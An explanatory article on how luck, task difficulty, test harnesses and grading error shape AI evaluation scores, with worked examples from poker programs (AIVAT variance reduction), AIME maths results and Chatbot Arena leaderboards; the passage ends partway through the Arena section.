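# Separating AI Skill from Luck, Task Difficulty and Test Conditions in Evaluations

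## What a test score is made of

Evaluators give an AI system a set of questions, tasks or scenarios, grade what it produces, and publish a number, such as the share of coding problems a language model solved, the money a poker program won per hand, or the crashes a driverless car had per million miles. The number depends on the system's skill, but also on how hard the tasks were, the conditions during the test, and chance, so two systems can trade places in a ranking even though neither has changed. People nonetheless read these numbers as facts about the system alone.

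Much of the vocabulary comes from educational testing, which has dealt with the same problem for over a century. An item is one question, task or scenario in a test. A run is one complete attempt by a system at an item or the whole test. Ability is the stable tendency to succeed that the test is meant to estimate.

### Five parts of a score

A rough account of any score looks like this:

observed score = ability − item difficulty + effect of the environment + run-to-run chance + grading error

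Ability is the part of a score that evaluators want to measure. A chatbot that can split a restaurant bill today can very probably split a different one tomorrow. Evaluators can't observe ability directly, so they have to infer it from results that also contain the other four parts.

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) illustrates item difficulty with an example about exams. If one model scores 50% on this year's exam and another scored 60% on last year's, the second model may be better, or last year's exam may have been easier.

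The environment is everything outside the system that affects the result. CORE-Bench is a benchmark (a standard set of items) that tests whether AI agents (programs that act through tools over many steps) can rerun the code behind published scientific papers. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* describes a task that required a dataset from a web address that no longer worked. No agent could have passed this task, however capable, and the benchmark's makers removed it.

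Chance differences between runs are hard to eliminate. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues gave agents each task five times. Where the provider allowed it, they set the model's "temperature", which controls how randomly it picks each word, to zero. The agents still often passed a task on one attempt and failed it on another. Rounding in the hardware's arithmetic and the load on a shared server can be enough to change which word the model picks.

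A test score also depends on the grader. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes a simulated airline test in which the company's model Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the booking policy that got the customer a better result than the expected answer, and was marked as failing the item. Flawed test items can be common. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks in a popular customer-service benchmark, because an earlier audit had found errors in the other 24. Accuracy rose for all agents on the 26 clean tasks.

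The sum above is bookkeeping and should not be taken too literally. A pass rate cannot go above 100%, and the parts interact: a change of software can help one model and hurt another. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, uses a sparer version, in which the score on question *i* is

sᵢ = xᵢ + εᵢ

Here xᵢ is the average score the model would get on that question over endless retries, and εᵢ is the random deviation from that average in one try. Difficulty, a dead link and a wrong answer key all affect xᵢ, so repetition reduces only the fourth problem, run-to-run chance. If the answer key is wrong, a thousand reruns give a precise estimate of xᵢ, but xᵢ still includes the error from the key.

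### What a system controls

An evaluator can find which parts of a score belong to the system by considering what would change if the system stayed the same but the items or surroundings were different. The system does not control the parts that would change. A poker program does not control its cards, and an agent does not control whether a website is still up. Control can also be partial. A driverless car does not control the rain but does choose its speed in it, so an evaluator should remove the effect rain would have on any driver and keep the effect of the car's own response.

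Economists worked out a version of this for wages, where an employer who sees results but not effort must decide what else should affect pay. In *Moral hazard and observability*, Holmström (1979) proved that an extra signal is worth using exactly when it carries information about the worker's actions beyond what the result already carries. This is now called the informativeness principle. For example, if a repairman's machine can break down because of a part outside his care, knowing which part failed allows a better contract. In the Nobel lecture *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, Holmström (2016) pointed out that rivals' results can also be worth using, although the worker has no control over them, because they carry information about conditions. Holmström also warned that taking the oil price out of oil executives' pay altogether would distort their investment decisions, since responding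 to the price is part of their job.

### Two models, two mixes of questions

Suppose model A answers 90% of easy questions correctly and 40% of hard ones, while model B manages 92% and 62%. B is better at both. Now give A a test in which 80% of the questions are easy, and B a test in which 20% are:

A: 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 40% = 80%

B: 0.2 × 92% + 0.8 × 62% = 68%

A appears to lead by 12 points. Giving both models the same mix undoes this, whichever mix it is.

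| Share of easy questions | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 86% |
| 50% | 65% | 77% |
| 20% | 50% | 68% |

The misleading comparison takes A's figure from the top row and B's from the bottom one. Along any single row B wins.

Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Sycophancy and Skepticism in LLM Causal Judgment* (2026) includes a university example in its test questions for language models. One department admits a smaller share of its applicants overall than another, yet it admits a larger share of its science applicants and a larger share of its humanities applicants. This happens because the two departments attract different mixes of science and humanities applicants.

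More testing would not have helped. With ten thousand questions each, A's lead would be statistically overwhelming but just as wrong. Giving both the same questions would help. Where that isn't possible, item response theory can be used to estimate how hard each question was by fitting abilities and difficulties together.

*Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) compared models subject by subject and found that 29.5% of model pairs swapped order between science and "Art & Sports". For these pairs, no mix of subjects is neutral, because the mix determines which model scores higher overall. Giving both models the same test makes the comparison fair on that test, but somebody still has to decide how much science to include.

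### How far chance can move a score

The standard error is the typical distance between an estimate and the value that unlimited testing would give. For a pass rate *p* on *n* independent items it is

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

Wang calculates this for HumanEval, a widely used set of 164 programming problems. For a model that solves half of them, the standard error is 4 percentage points. When two models are compared, both scores have this kind of error, so the gap between them has to reach about 11 points to be significant at the usual 5% level. Halving the error takes four times as many problems. It is easier to compare the models problem by problem on the same set and average several answers to each problem, which reduces the gap needed to between 2 and 4 points.

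The word "independent" matters in that definition because reading tests often ask many questions about one passage, and a model that misreads the passage gets several of them wrong. On DROP, one such test, Miller found a standard error of 1.34 points after accounting for the shared passages, compared with 0.44 when the questions were treated as independent.

Part of the error comes from the model's varying answers and part from the choice of questions. If the model answers each question *K* times, the variance (the squared standard error) of its average score is

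(Var(x) + E[σ²]/K) / n

where Var(x) is the spread in the model's chance of success from question to question and E[σ²] is the average scatter of its answers to a single question. Miller takes a case where the chances of success spread evenly between 0 and 1. The two terms are then 1/12 and 1/6. A second answer to every question cuts the variance by a third, and no number of further answers can cut it by more than two thirds. The rest is down to which questions the test happened to contain.

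Whether that remainder matters depends on the claim. NIST's *New Report* (2026), from the US standards institute, separates accuracy on a benchmark's fixed questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. Only claims about the wider population have to include the extra uncertainty, but almost everyone who quotes a benchmark score is making that kind of claim. Two benchmarks can also have the same average score but different mixtures of the two variances. A group of models averaged roughly 83% both on word problems about small tables and on judging whether arguments were logically valid. Their answers to any one table question were more consistent than their answers to any one logic question, but the table questions differed more from one another.

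Neither term covers error from grading. When a language model grades the answers, the choice of model and the wording of its instructions add error that the usual formula omits. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) shows that nominal 95% intervals then contain the true value less often as the data grow, because the intervals narrow around an estimate that is still off. Generalizability theory, which also comes from educational testing, divides the variance among questions, judges and runs.

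A standard error belongs to one score. Reliability belongs to a whole set of scores, and is the share of their variance that reflects real differences between the things measured:

reliability = true variance / total variance

*Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break* (2026) reports figures from a university computer-science exam. The variance between students was 48.69 and the leftover variance was 5.73, which gives a reliability of 48.69/54.42, or 0.89. This estimate is generous because the leftover variance reflects disagreement in marking, and a student who was lucky in the exam's choice of questions still counts as a better student. Reliability also depends on who sits the exam, which matters for AI leaderboards because the top models are often nearly equal in ability. In a class of near-equals with a true variance of only 5.73, the same marking would give a reliability of 0.5.

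Low reliability has a consequence that catches people out again and again: extreme scores tend to fall back on retesting. Whoever comes top of a noisy test probably had both high ability and good luck, and only the ability carries over. In the simplest case the expected result of a retest is

average + reliability × (first score − average)

A student 10 points above the class average should score about 9 points above it next time if reliability is 0.89, and 5 points above it if reliability is 0.5. Low scores should rise toward the average for the same reason. In an extreme case, twenty models all have exactly a 50% chance of answering each of 100 questions correctly. The standard error of each score is 5 points, and the best of the twenty will score about 59% on average. If that model is tested again, its expected score is 50%, even though the model has not changed.

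Regression to the mean also affects questions selected because models got them wrong. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of tasks that people find easy. They kept a starting question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries. If each model had a 95% chance of answering correctly on each try, the chance of at least one error in twenty tries would still be 64%. Many questions could therefore be kept because of a chance error, and the same models would do better on them the second time. The published scores come from 18 other models, so those particular errors don't affect the results.

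### When inconsistency counts

So far we have treated run-to-run chance as noise to average away. That is right when the question is what a model *can* do. If it solves a problem nine times in ten, the one failure was bad luck. But someone about to let the model handle customers' refunds unsupervised wants to know about that failure. By the test of control, this kind of luck also belongs to the system, because the result varies even when nothing outside the system changes.

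Evaluators have a measure for each purpose. One, written pass@k, is the chance that at least one of *k* tries succeeds. The other, pass^k, is the chance that all of them do. For an agent that succeeds 75% of the time, three tries give about 98% on the first measure and 42% on the second. Anthropic recommends pass@k for tools where one success is enough and pass^k where users expect the same behaviour every time. Rabanser and colleagues draw the line at supervision: an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant and still be unacceptable on its own. (They call this quality "reliability", as many AI papers do. "Dependability" avoids a clash with the variance ratio.)

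Even on easy questions, a model's accuracy on a single try can be much higher than its rate of getting every try right. In Humanity's First Exam, the five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. When they had to be right on all four tries at all four versions of a question, their average fell to 85.8%. If each of those sixteen tries had an independent 97% chance of success, all of them would succeed only 61% of the time. The failures must therefore cluster on particular questions, so a good part of them are due to difficulty rather than luck.

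Agents' scores can also vary because their equipment fails. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) runs every task five times and discards the runs in which credit ran out or the test machine died. It then counts the agent's own inconsistency against it, and calls passing a task only once in five runs "luck recorded as competence". This seems the right way to measure dependability, at least if the agent's eventual users will have better equipment.

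A model that answers consistently is not necessarily accurate. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) examined 61 cases in which a model behaved the same way in every run on a hard question, and in 52 of them the model was wrong every time. Setting the temperature to zero makes answers more consistent, but it moves the variation from repeated answers to differences between questions, which averaging repeated runs cannot reduce. Miller's analysis implies that if a model gets one true-or-false question right 60% of the time and another right 40% of the time, at temperature zero it will always get the first right and the second wrong.

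The harness, the software that gives a model its prompts, tools and limits during a test, could also be treated as either part of the system or part of its surroundings. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games whose rules the player has to discover. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) reported that its model GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games with the official harness, which discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest part of a long history. When the reasoning was kept and the history summarised, the same model scored 38.3%. OpenAI has an interest in the higher figure, but it uses these settings in its own products.

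The benchmark's organisers later found a similar effect. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the newer model's best score is 62.7% with the organisers' standard harness and 99.9% with one that uses the provider's memory features. ARC Prize uses the first kind of score to compare models through one minimal interface and the second to measure how well a model does with the tools its maker designed for it, and has said it will publish both. Knowing which harness was used matters a good deal when comparing scores. On ARC Prize's *Results* page, OpenAI's entries rise from 7.78% for GPT-5.6 in July to 99.95% for GPT-6 in September. GPT-6 reached 62.7% on the standard harness, so about 37 of those 92 points appear to come from the change of harness.

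A harness that raises one model's score can lower another's. On CORE-Bench, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 42% with the organisers' harness and 78% with Claude Code, which Anthropic makes (corrections to the grading then raised the score to 95%). The older Opus 4.1 scored almost 10 points lower with Claude Code than with the organisers' harness, so it beat Opus 4.5 only with the organisers' harness. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) tested Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 on a different set of tasks and found no advantage for the makers' harnesses over METR's own. Evaluators have no standard correction for these differences. Such a score reflects the model and the harness together, so anyone who wants to credit the model alone has to test it in more than one harness.

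## Poker programs: subtracting the luck of the cards

In poker, an evaluator can calculate how lucky a player's cards were and take that luck out of the result, because after a fair shuffle every unseen card is equally likely to come next. In most other tests of AI systems, nobody knows exactly how chance enters the score. Most of the research uses heads-up no-limit Texas hold'em, a two-player game. Each player gets two private cards, five shared cards appear in stages, and at each stage the players can bet any amount up to everything they have. Researchers count winnings in multiples of the big blind, the larger of the two compulsory bets that open each hand.

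*GTO Wizard Benchmark* (Provost, Ilenic and colleagues, 2026) reports that a strong professional wins about 5 big blinds per 100 hands. Results vary far more than that from hand to hand, with a standard deviation of about 13 big blinds per hand in simulations from *AIVAT* (Burch, Schmid and colleagues, 2017). After 5,000 hands, the standard error is then 13/√5,000 ≈ 0.18 big blinds per hand, or 18 per 100 hands, so a player who wins 5 per 100 in the long run will still be behind about four times in ten. It would take roughly 260,000 hands for a win rate of 5 per 100 to differ significantly from zero.

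### Two long matches

In 2015 the program Claudico played 80,000 hands against four professionals over thirteen days. It lost by more than 9 big blinds per 100 hands, which professionals consider a huge margin. Yet the result was only on the edge of statistical significance (Burch, Schmid and colleagues, 2018, the published version of *AIVAT*).

In January 2017 another program, Libratus, beat four heads-up specialists by 14.7 big blinds per 100 hands. The match took 120,000 hands over 20 days and had a $200,000 prize pool. *AV-AIVAT* (Li, Chen and Huang, 2026) reports the result's significance as 99.98%. The margin was about 1.6 times as large as in Claudico's match, and the match had 1.5 times as many hands. If the results of individual hands varied equally in both matches, Libratus's result was about twice as many standard errors from zero as Claudico's (1.6 × √1.5), enough to turn a borderline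 result into a clear one.

Both matches already used a simple correction for luck called duplicate dealing. The organisers paired the professionals and put the partners in separate rooms. If one partner held aces against the program's kings, the program held the aces against the other partner's kings. Adding the two results cancels some of the luck. The method takes two people because one person would recognise the cards the second time.

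*Search in Imperfect Information Games* (Schmid, 2021) describes the improvement from duplicate dealing as modest. Each pair of hands counts as only one measurement, so the method halves the data. The two tables also stop matching as soon as somebody bets differently, so the same aces can win a whole stack at one table and only the compulsory bets at the other.

### Correcting for each card

A more powerful approach uses a control variate, a quantity that tends to rise and fall with the result and whose true average the evaluator already knows. Kim and Sandholm (2026), in *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation*, write the general form as

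corrected result = v − c(w − ω)

where v is the raw result, w is the control variate, ω is its known average and c is any constant. Since w − ω averages zero, the correction does not change the expected result. It does change the variance. With the best choice of c, the variance falls to 1 − ρ² of what it was, where ρ is the correlation between v and w. A correlation of 0.9 leaves 19% of the variance, so about a fifth as many hands would do.

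In poker, the control variate is an estimate of how much each card helped. Suppose a card is about to come, and card o has probability p(o). The evaluator has some way of estimating u(o), the value of the position to the player once card o is on the table. The value before the card is the average of these estimates, weighted by their probabilities. The correction is the value before minus the value after the card that actually came, o*:

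k = Σ p(o)u(o) − u(o*)

We average k over every card that could have come, weighting each by its probability. The first term is the same for every card, and the second averages Σ p(o)u(o), so they cancel and k averages exactly zero. This works because the "before" value is calculated from the "after" values and the true probabilities, whereas two separate guesses would not cancel.

Suppose the next card in a hand is equally likely to be worth +50 or −50 to the player, so the hand's expected value before the card is 0. If the good card comes and the player ends up winning 60, the correction is 0 − 50 = −50 and the corrected result is +10. If the bad card comes and the player loses 40, the correction is +50 and the corrected result is again +10. In both cases, the player finished 10 above the value of the card.

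The estimates don't have to be right for the average to be right:

| Estimated values of the two cards | Result with the good card | Result with the bad card | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | +60 | −40 | +10 |
| +50 and −50 | +10 | +10 | +10 |
| +20 and −20 | +40 | −20 | +10 |
| −50 and +50 | +110 | −90 | +10 |

Estimates that are too small remove only part of the luck, and estimates with the wrong sign make the results noisier than no correction. The average is +10 in every row.

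By 2009, poker researchers had two methods that corrected for the luck of the cards and nothing else. DIVAT (2006) took its estimates from a complete strategy for all the players, and its successor, MIVAT (2009), allowed estimates from any source.

### Adding the player's own dice

Good poker players have to act partly at random, since an opponent can exploit someone who bluffs only in predictable places. This adds a second kind of luck. If the evaluator knows a player's strategy, AIVAT (action-informed value assessment tool) can correct for that player's random choices in the same way as for the cards. Suppose a program bluffs a quarter of the time in a certain position, which the evaluator values at +8 after a bluff and 0 after a check. The value before the choice is 0.25 × 8 = +2. If the program bluffs, the correction is 2 − 8 = −6, and if it checks, the correction is +2. These corrections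 also average zero (0.25 × −6 + 0.75 × 2 = 0).

This correction removes only the effect of the particular random draw, so the program's skill still affects its results. That skill lies in how often it bluffs, and a program that bluffs too often will still have a lower average after the correction. The same correction can't be made for a human opponent, because nobody knows the probabilities behind a person's choices.

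AIVAT also borrows an idea from 2008 called imaginary observations. The opponent can't see the program's private cards, and so would have acted in the same way whatever they were. The evaluator can therefore replace the one result that occurred with an average over all the private cards the program might have held, giving more weight to cards with which it would have been likely to bet as it did. If it would have played two equally likely hands identically, and one wins 40 while the other loses 20, the hand counts as +10 whichever one it held. The full estimate is

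AIVAT = Σ π(z)v(z) / Σ π(z) + Σ k

Here z runs over the possible endings that differ only in the program's private cards, v(z) is the payoff at z, and π(z) is the probability that the deal and the program's own choices would lead to z. The last term adds up the corrections for every card and every choice by the program. The full method also averages these corrections over the program's possible private cards.

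Burch and colleagues proved that the whole estimate is unbiased, meaning that its average equals the player's true expected winnings. A player therefore cannot raise its expected score by adapting its play to the correction.

### How much luck the method removes

In the 2017 version of the paper, Burch and colleagues had a weak program play a million hands of no-limit hold'em against itself, so that its true win rate was zero. The big blind was 2 chips.

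| Method | Standard deviation per hand, in chips | Hands needed, compared with raw winnings |
|---|---|---|
| Raw winnings | 25.96 | 100% |
| MIVAT | 21.29 | 67% |
| MIVAT with imaginary observations | 16.07 | 38% |
| AIVAT | 8.10 | 10% |

The value estimates in this test were too crude to distinguish most combinations of cards. In Leduc hold'em, a miniature poker game made for research, the researchers could calculate nearly perfect estimates. With these, AIVAT removed 99.8% of the standard deviation while using only one player's strategy. Against an opponent who called or raised at random, the same estimates fitted less well, and AIVAT removed between 48% and 75%, depending on whose strategies it used.

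The main test with people was a match in late 2016 between the program DeepStack and 33 professionals, who played 44,852 hands. DeepStack won 49.2 ± 22.0 big blinds per 100 hands in raw chips and 48.6 ± 4.0 after correction (95% intervals, as given by Schmid). Burch and colleagues report that the standard deviation fell by 85%, which means the same precision requires 44 times fewer hands. The two intervals imply a smaller factor of about 30. DeepStack had to estimate the value of positions to play, and these estimates were much better than those in the simulation.

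DeepStack's overall win was significant even without the correction, which made a bigger difference to the results against individual opponents. Eleven opponents finished 3,000 hands each, and DeepStack beat ten of them by a significant margin. Against one it won 17.0 ± 9.9. Scaling up the raw interval for the whole match suggests that the uncorrected interval would have been about ± 85. Burch and colleagues contrast these few hours of play per person with the nearly three weeks that Libratus needed. That comparison somewhat overstates AIVAT's benefit, because DeepStack was also winning by more than three times as much as Libratus, and larger margins take fewer hands to establish.

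A correction can also change who appears to have won. Pluribus, a program for six-player poker, lost 7.0 big blinds per 100 hands over 10,000 hands against professionals, with a standard error of 8.8. AIVAT changed this to a win of 4.8, with a standard error of 2.5. Kim and Sandholm say this showed that Pluribus was superhuman. (Sandholm is one of its creators.) The corrected figure is much better evidence than the raw one, but it is 1.9 standard errors above zero, which passes a one-sided test at the 5% level and narrowly misses a two-sided one.

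### Language models against a poker program

Provost and colleagues set up a server where anyone can test a system against GTO Wizard AI, a very strong poker program, and get results with this kind of correction. They had language models play 5,000 hands each. GPT-4 lost 136.2 big blinds per 100 hands, more than twice the 64.6 lost by a trivial program that folded whenever it could. The best model, GPT-5.3, lost 16.

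Li, Wang and Huang (2026), in *PokerSkill*, used the same server to test whether written advice helps. Their software classifies the cards and the betting so far, looks up the relevant advice from human experts, and offers the language model a few sensible moves to choose from. Each model again played at least 5,000 hands. The results, in big blinds per 100 hands, were:

| Model | Ordinary prompt | With PokerSkill |
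|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | −13.2 ± 2.5 | −5.7 ± 2.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −20.4 ± 4.4 | −8.0 ± 2.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | −17.0 ± 2.8 | −8.7 ± 6.4 |

Software that always took the first move on the advice list lost 13.2 ± 1.9, the same as GPT-5.5 without advice. GPT-5.5 with the advice did better than either.

How firm these gains are depends on the error bars, which the paper describes inconsistently. It calls them one standard error beside the results, but an appendix says that all its intervals are 95% intervals, which are about twice as wide. GPT-5.5's gain is significant either way. Opus 4.7's gain is significant only if the bars are 95% intervals, which would make it 2.3 standard errors rather than 1.2. The paper gives Opus 4.6's ordinary-prompt score an error bar of ± 4.4, but Provost and colleagues, the source of that score, give ± 8.6. The ratio between the two is almost exactly the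 ratio between a 95% interval and a standard error. The GPT scores from the same source kept their original error bars, so the comparison may mix the two kinds.

*PokerSkill* reports that the correction reduces variance about 30-fold, which would make 5,000 corrected hands as informative as 150,000 raw ones. At the paper's prices for running the models, 150,000 hands would cost between $10,500 and $45,000 per model. Other figures for the same server differ. Provost and colleagues say ten times fewer hands are needed, which matches the 2017 simulation and may come from it. In *AV-AIVAT*, Li and colleagues compared raw and corrected results for 71,439 hands played by 15 language-model agents and found a median 54-fold reduction. This last figure is the best supported of the three, though the factor will vary with the players and the quality of the value estimates.

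The formula in *PokerSkill* also differs from the original. It reads

corrected result = v − Σ (E[v | s, a] − E[v | s])

where s is a position, a is the action taken there, and the expected values assume that play follows a near-perfect reference strategy. The sum covers "decision points", with no restriction on whose decisions they are. For GTO Wizard AI's own moves this is fine, if it really draws them from the reference strategy. For the language model's moves it would be wrong. Suppose the model always makes a move worth −30 where the reference strategy would average 0. The formula would add 30 every time and erase the mistake. The corrections average zero only if the probabilities are those of the player who is acting.

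The formula also leaves out the averaging over private cards, which reduces precision but causes no bias. Neither problem necessarily affects the published scores, because GTO Wizard's server calculated them. The models' steady losses also suggest that the server's calculation does not cancel out their mistakes.

A luck-adjusted score still depends on the opponent. GTO Wizard AI plays a fixed strategy and doesn't try to exploit weaknesses. Provost and colleagues compare this with rock-paper-scissors, where even someone who always plays rock breaks even on average against a perfectly random opponent. The language models mix their play too little and would probably lose more to an opponent who adapted to them. Adjusting for luck gives a more precise estimate of the result against GTO Wizard AI, but does little to measure that weakness.

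### Value estimates fitted to the results

Although any value estimates give the right average, choosing them to make the results least noisy can be badly misleading, as Kim and Sandholm showed. They had an optimiser assign a value to every position in the 10,000 Pluribus hands so that the corrected results varied as little as possible. All fourteen players, including Pluribus, then appeared to win more than 200 big blinds per 100 hands, with small standard errors. They cannot all have won, because every chip a player wins is lost by another player.

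Next they used the optimiser to seek statistical significance. For each player, it found one set of values that produced a statistically significant win and another that produced a statistically significant loss from the same hands.

The proof that corrections average to zero assumes that the estimates do not depend on which card was dealt. In the toy hand, an evaluator who has already seen the good card could value it at −1,000 and the other at +1,000, which would add 1,000 to the player's result. The effect would average out over many repeats of the same situation, but most positions in a real match occur only once.

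Kim and Sandholm's remedy is to fix the value estimates before looking at the results. *AV-AIVAT* lets the estimates improve during a match, as long as those used for each hand come only from earlier hands.

Kim and Sandholm propose a second remedy for estimates that are honest but poor. They calculate how uncertain the estimates make each hand's corrected result, and give less weight to the more uncertain hands. On the Pluribus data, this lowered the standard error from 9.9 to 7.5 big blinds per 100 hands, equivalent to needing 43% fewer hands. However, the raw results had a standard error of 8.8, so the unweighted correction had increased the error, and the reduction in hands needed is about 27% compared with no correction. Weighting can also introduce bias if the uncertain hands tend to be the winning or losing ones. Here they estimated the bias at 0.3, which is small compared with the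 gain in precision.

Correcting for luck also doesn't make it safe to keep checking the score and stop when it looks good. In a simulated leaderboard of equally good players, Li and colleagues found that stopping as soon as an ordinary confidence interval looked favourable produced false winners 61% of the time. They recommend wider intervals that remain valid however often the evaluator checks the score.

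### When the correction is exact

To give exactly the right average, the method needs value estimates chosen in advance, the probability of every chance event it corrects for, and a full record of each hand. The probabilities are known for a deck of cards but not for a market's returns. The record must include private cards that a player folded without showing, because they affect what each position was worth.

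Correcting for a player's choices also requires knowing that player's strategy, meaning the probability of every action it might have taken. Without this, AIVAT reduces to MIVAT. The result is still correct on average, but much more of the luck remains. The strategy of Pluribus is not public, so Kim and Sandholm could correct its 10,000 hands only for the cards. With the standard version of MIVAT, the standard error was 8.5 big blinds per 100 hands, only slightly below the 8.8 of the raw results. The program's creators, who had the strategy, reduced it to 2.5.

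## Mathematics contests: few problems, uneven years and lucky runs

A mathematics contest sets only a few new problems each year, whereas a poker evaluator can always deal more hands. Developers of language models still use contest problems because graders can check the answers and a model cannot have trained on problems written after its training. They use two contests most often. The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) is a US school contest with two papers a year, each with 15 questions that have whole-number answers. The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) asks the world's best school students for full proofs of six problems.

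One year's AIME has 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 percentage points. For a model that solves half of them, the standard error is about 9 points, and a 95% interval runs from roughly 32% to 68%. Two such models tested on separate sets of 30 problems would have to score about 25 points apart for the difference to be statistically significant. Testing both models on the same 30 problems reduces the gap needed, but scores still vary by chance from run to run.

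### Twenty runs of the same model

In early 2025, many research groups were publishing small open models and reporting that reinforcement learning had improved the models' mathematics. In reinforcement learning, a model practises on problems, and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. The groups tested their models with different software and settings, and some averaged 64 runs while others relied on one.

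Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, ran nine of these models 20 times each on three tests. They changed only the random seed between runs, which is the number that starts the random draws a model uses to pick its words. Scores varied by up to 15 points on the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, and by up to 13 points on 40 problems from an easier US contest.

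The paper calls these figures standard deviations, but they look more like gaps between the best and worst runs. If a model's answers to different problems are independent, the standard deviation of its score on 30 fixed problems cannot exceed 9.1 points. Most of the standard deviations in the paper's final results are between 3 and 7 points. With a standard deviation of 4 points, the best and worst of 20 runs will typically be 15 points apart.

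Averaging more runs removes only part of the uncertainty. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B, the starting point for many of the other models, averaged 28.7% on the 2024 AIME over ten runs, with a standard deviation of 4.8 points. The usual standard error for a single run, which also covers the choice of problems, is 8.3 points. Squaring both figures suggests that about a third of the variance came from the run and two thirds from the problems. Averaging ten runs gives a standard error of 1.5 points for the model's accuracy on those 30 problems, but almost 7 points for its accuracy on problems of that kind.

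Test conditions also affected scores. Changing the temperature moved some scores by up to 15 points, and changing a setting that limits the model to its likelier next words moved them by up to 8. Cutting off long answers lowered scores. One model's results on the 2024 AIME differed by up to 8 points across five computing clusters with different hardware. Some of that difference may be luck, since five averages of ten runs each would typically spread over about 4 points even on identical machines.

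### Which gains survived

Hochlehnert and colleagues then retested the published models on the same hardware and software, with ten runs on each year's AIME. These are some of the average scores, which have standard errors of roughly 1 to 2 points:

| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B (starting point) | 28.7% | 22.3% |
| Open-RS, average of three versions | 30.0% | 22.9% |
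| STILL-3 | 34.7% | 24.0% |
| FastCuRL | 36.3% | 27.0% |
| DeepScaleR | 37.0% | 30.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B (starting point) | 20.7% | 8.7% |
| Oat-Zero | 28.0% | 8.8% |
| LIMR | 30.7% | 7.8% |

Open-RS's developers had reported gains of 10 to 15 points on several tests, but the retest found no significant gain. LIMR and Oat-Zero beat their starting models by 7 to 10 points on the 2024 problems but showed no gain over them on the 2025 problems. Hochlehnert and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, meaning that the training suited a test the developers already had rather than mathematics in general. The evidence is that the lead over the starting models disappeared. A lower score alone would not show overfitting, because the 2025 problems were harder for the starting models too.

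Of the models built on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B, the paper credits only DeepScaleR with a robust improvement, which is a little harsh. It dismisses the other gains in its opening figure because they fall within the range of the starting model's single runs, but an average of ten runs varies only about a third as much as a single run. FastCuRL's lead, calculated from the published numbers, is 3.7 standard errors on the 2024 problems and 2.3 on the 2025 problems. With so many models and tests, a few leads of 2.3 standard errors would occur by chance, though one of 3.7 probably would not.

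Bigger gains held up better. Open Reasoner Zero, also trained with reinforcement learning, beat the standard chat version of the model it started from by 7 to 8 points in both years. OpenThinker, which was trained to imitate worked solutions from a larger model, beat the same chat version by more than 18 points in both years.

These results come from small models and public training methods from early 2025, so they are weak evidence of what reinforcement learning can do. Reinforcement learning has since become a normal part of training models to reason, and AI systems now get perfect scores on a far harder contest. The statistical problem also changes as models improve. A model that solves 97% of problems has a standard error of only 3 points on the AIME, but competing models will score within a problem or two of it, so the test can no longer rank them.

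Repeated runs are still useful for weaker or more complicated systems. Khoeurn, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *MARO*, compared a system of five cooperating agents that answers questions about Korean policy reports with a simpler system. They generated every set of answers three times and repeated the comparison with a second language model. The five-agent system's answers were more complete. They scored 0.06 higher for correctness on a two-point scale, with an interval from −0.08 to +0.20, but 0.12 lower with the second model.

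### The best of many tries

Noise misleads more when someone picks the highest of several results, because the top scorer has usually been lucky as well as able, so its score overstates its ability. Economists call this the winner's curse, after auctions in which the highest bidder tends to be whoever most overestimated the prize's value.

Suppose N entrants all have the same true score μ, and chance moves each result by a normally distributed amount with standard deviation σ. The probability that all N results fall below a given value is the probability for one result raised to the power N. From this it follows that

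expected best score = μ + σ × e(N), where e(N) = ∫ x · N · φ(x) · Φ(x)ᴺ⁻¹ dx

Here φ is the standard normal density and Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal draw falls below x. The table applies this to models that all have a true score of 50% on the same 30 AIME problems and a run-to-run standard deviation of 5 points.

| Equal entrants | e(N) | Expected best score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50% |
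| 2 | 0.56 | 53% |
| 5 | 1.16 | 56% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 58% |
| 20 | 1.87 | 59% |
| 50 | 2.25 | 61% |

A laboratory that trains ten equally good versions, runs each once and announces the best will report about 58%. The same happens if it tries ten prompts on one model. Most of the overstatement comes from the first few tries. Averaging ten runs of each version before choosing would reduce σ to 1.6 points and the overstatement to about 2.4 points.

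### Private variants in Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena is a public leaderboard on which visitors type a question, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The votes produce a rating for each model. In the Bradley–Terry model behind the ratings, a model with a lead of d points wins with probability

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A 100-point lead therefore means winning 64% of votes, and an 11-point lead means winning just under 52%.

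*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that companies were testing many unreleased versions of a model on Chatbot Arena and publishing a score only for the one they chose to release. The researchers counted 27 private variants from Meta between January and March 2025, before it released its Llama 4 models, and 10 from Google in the same period. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard.

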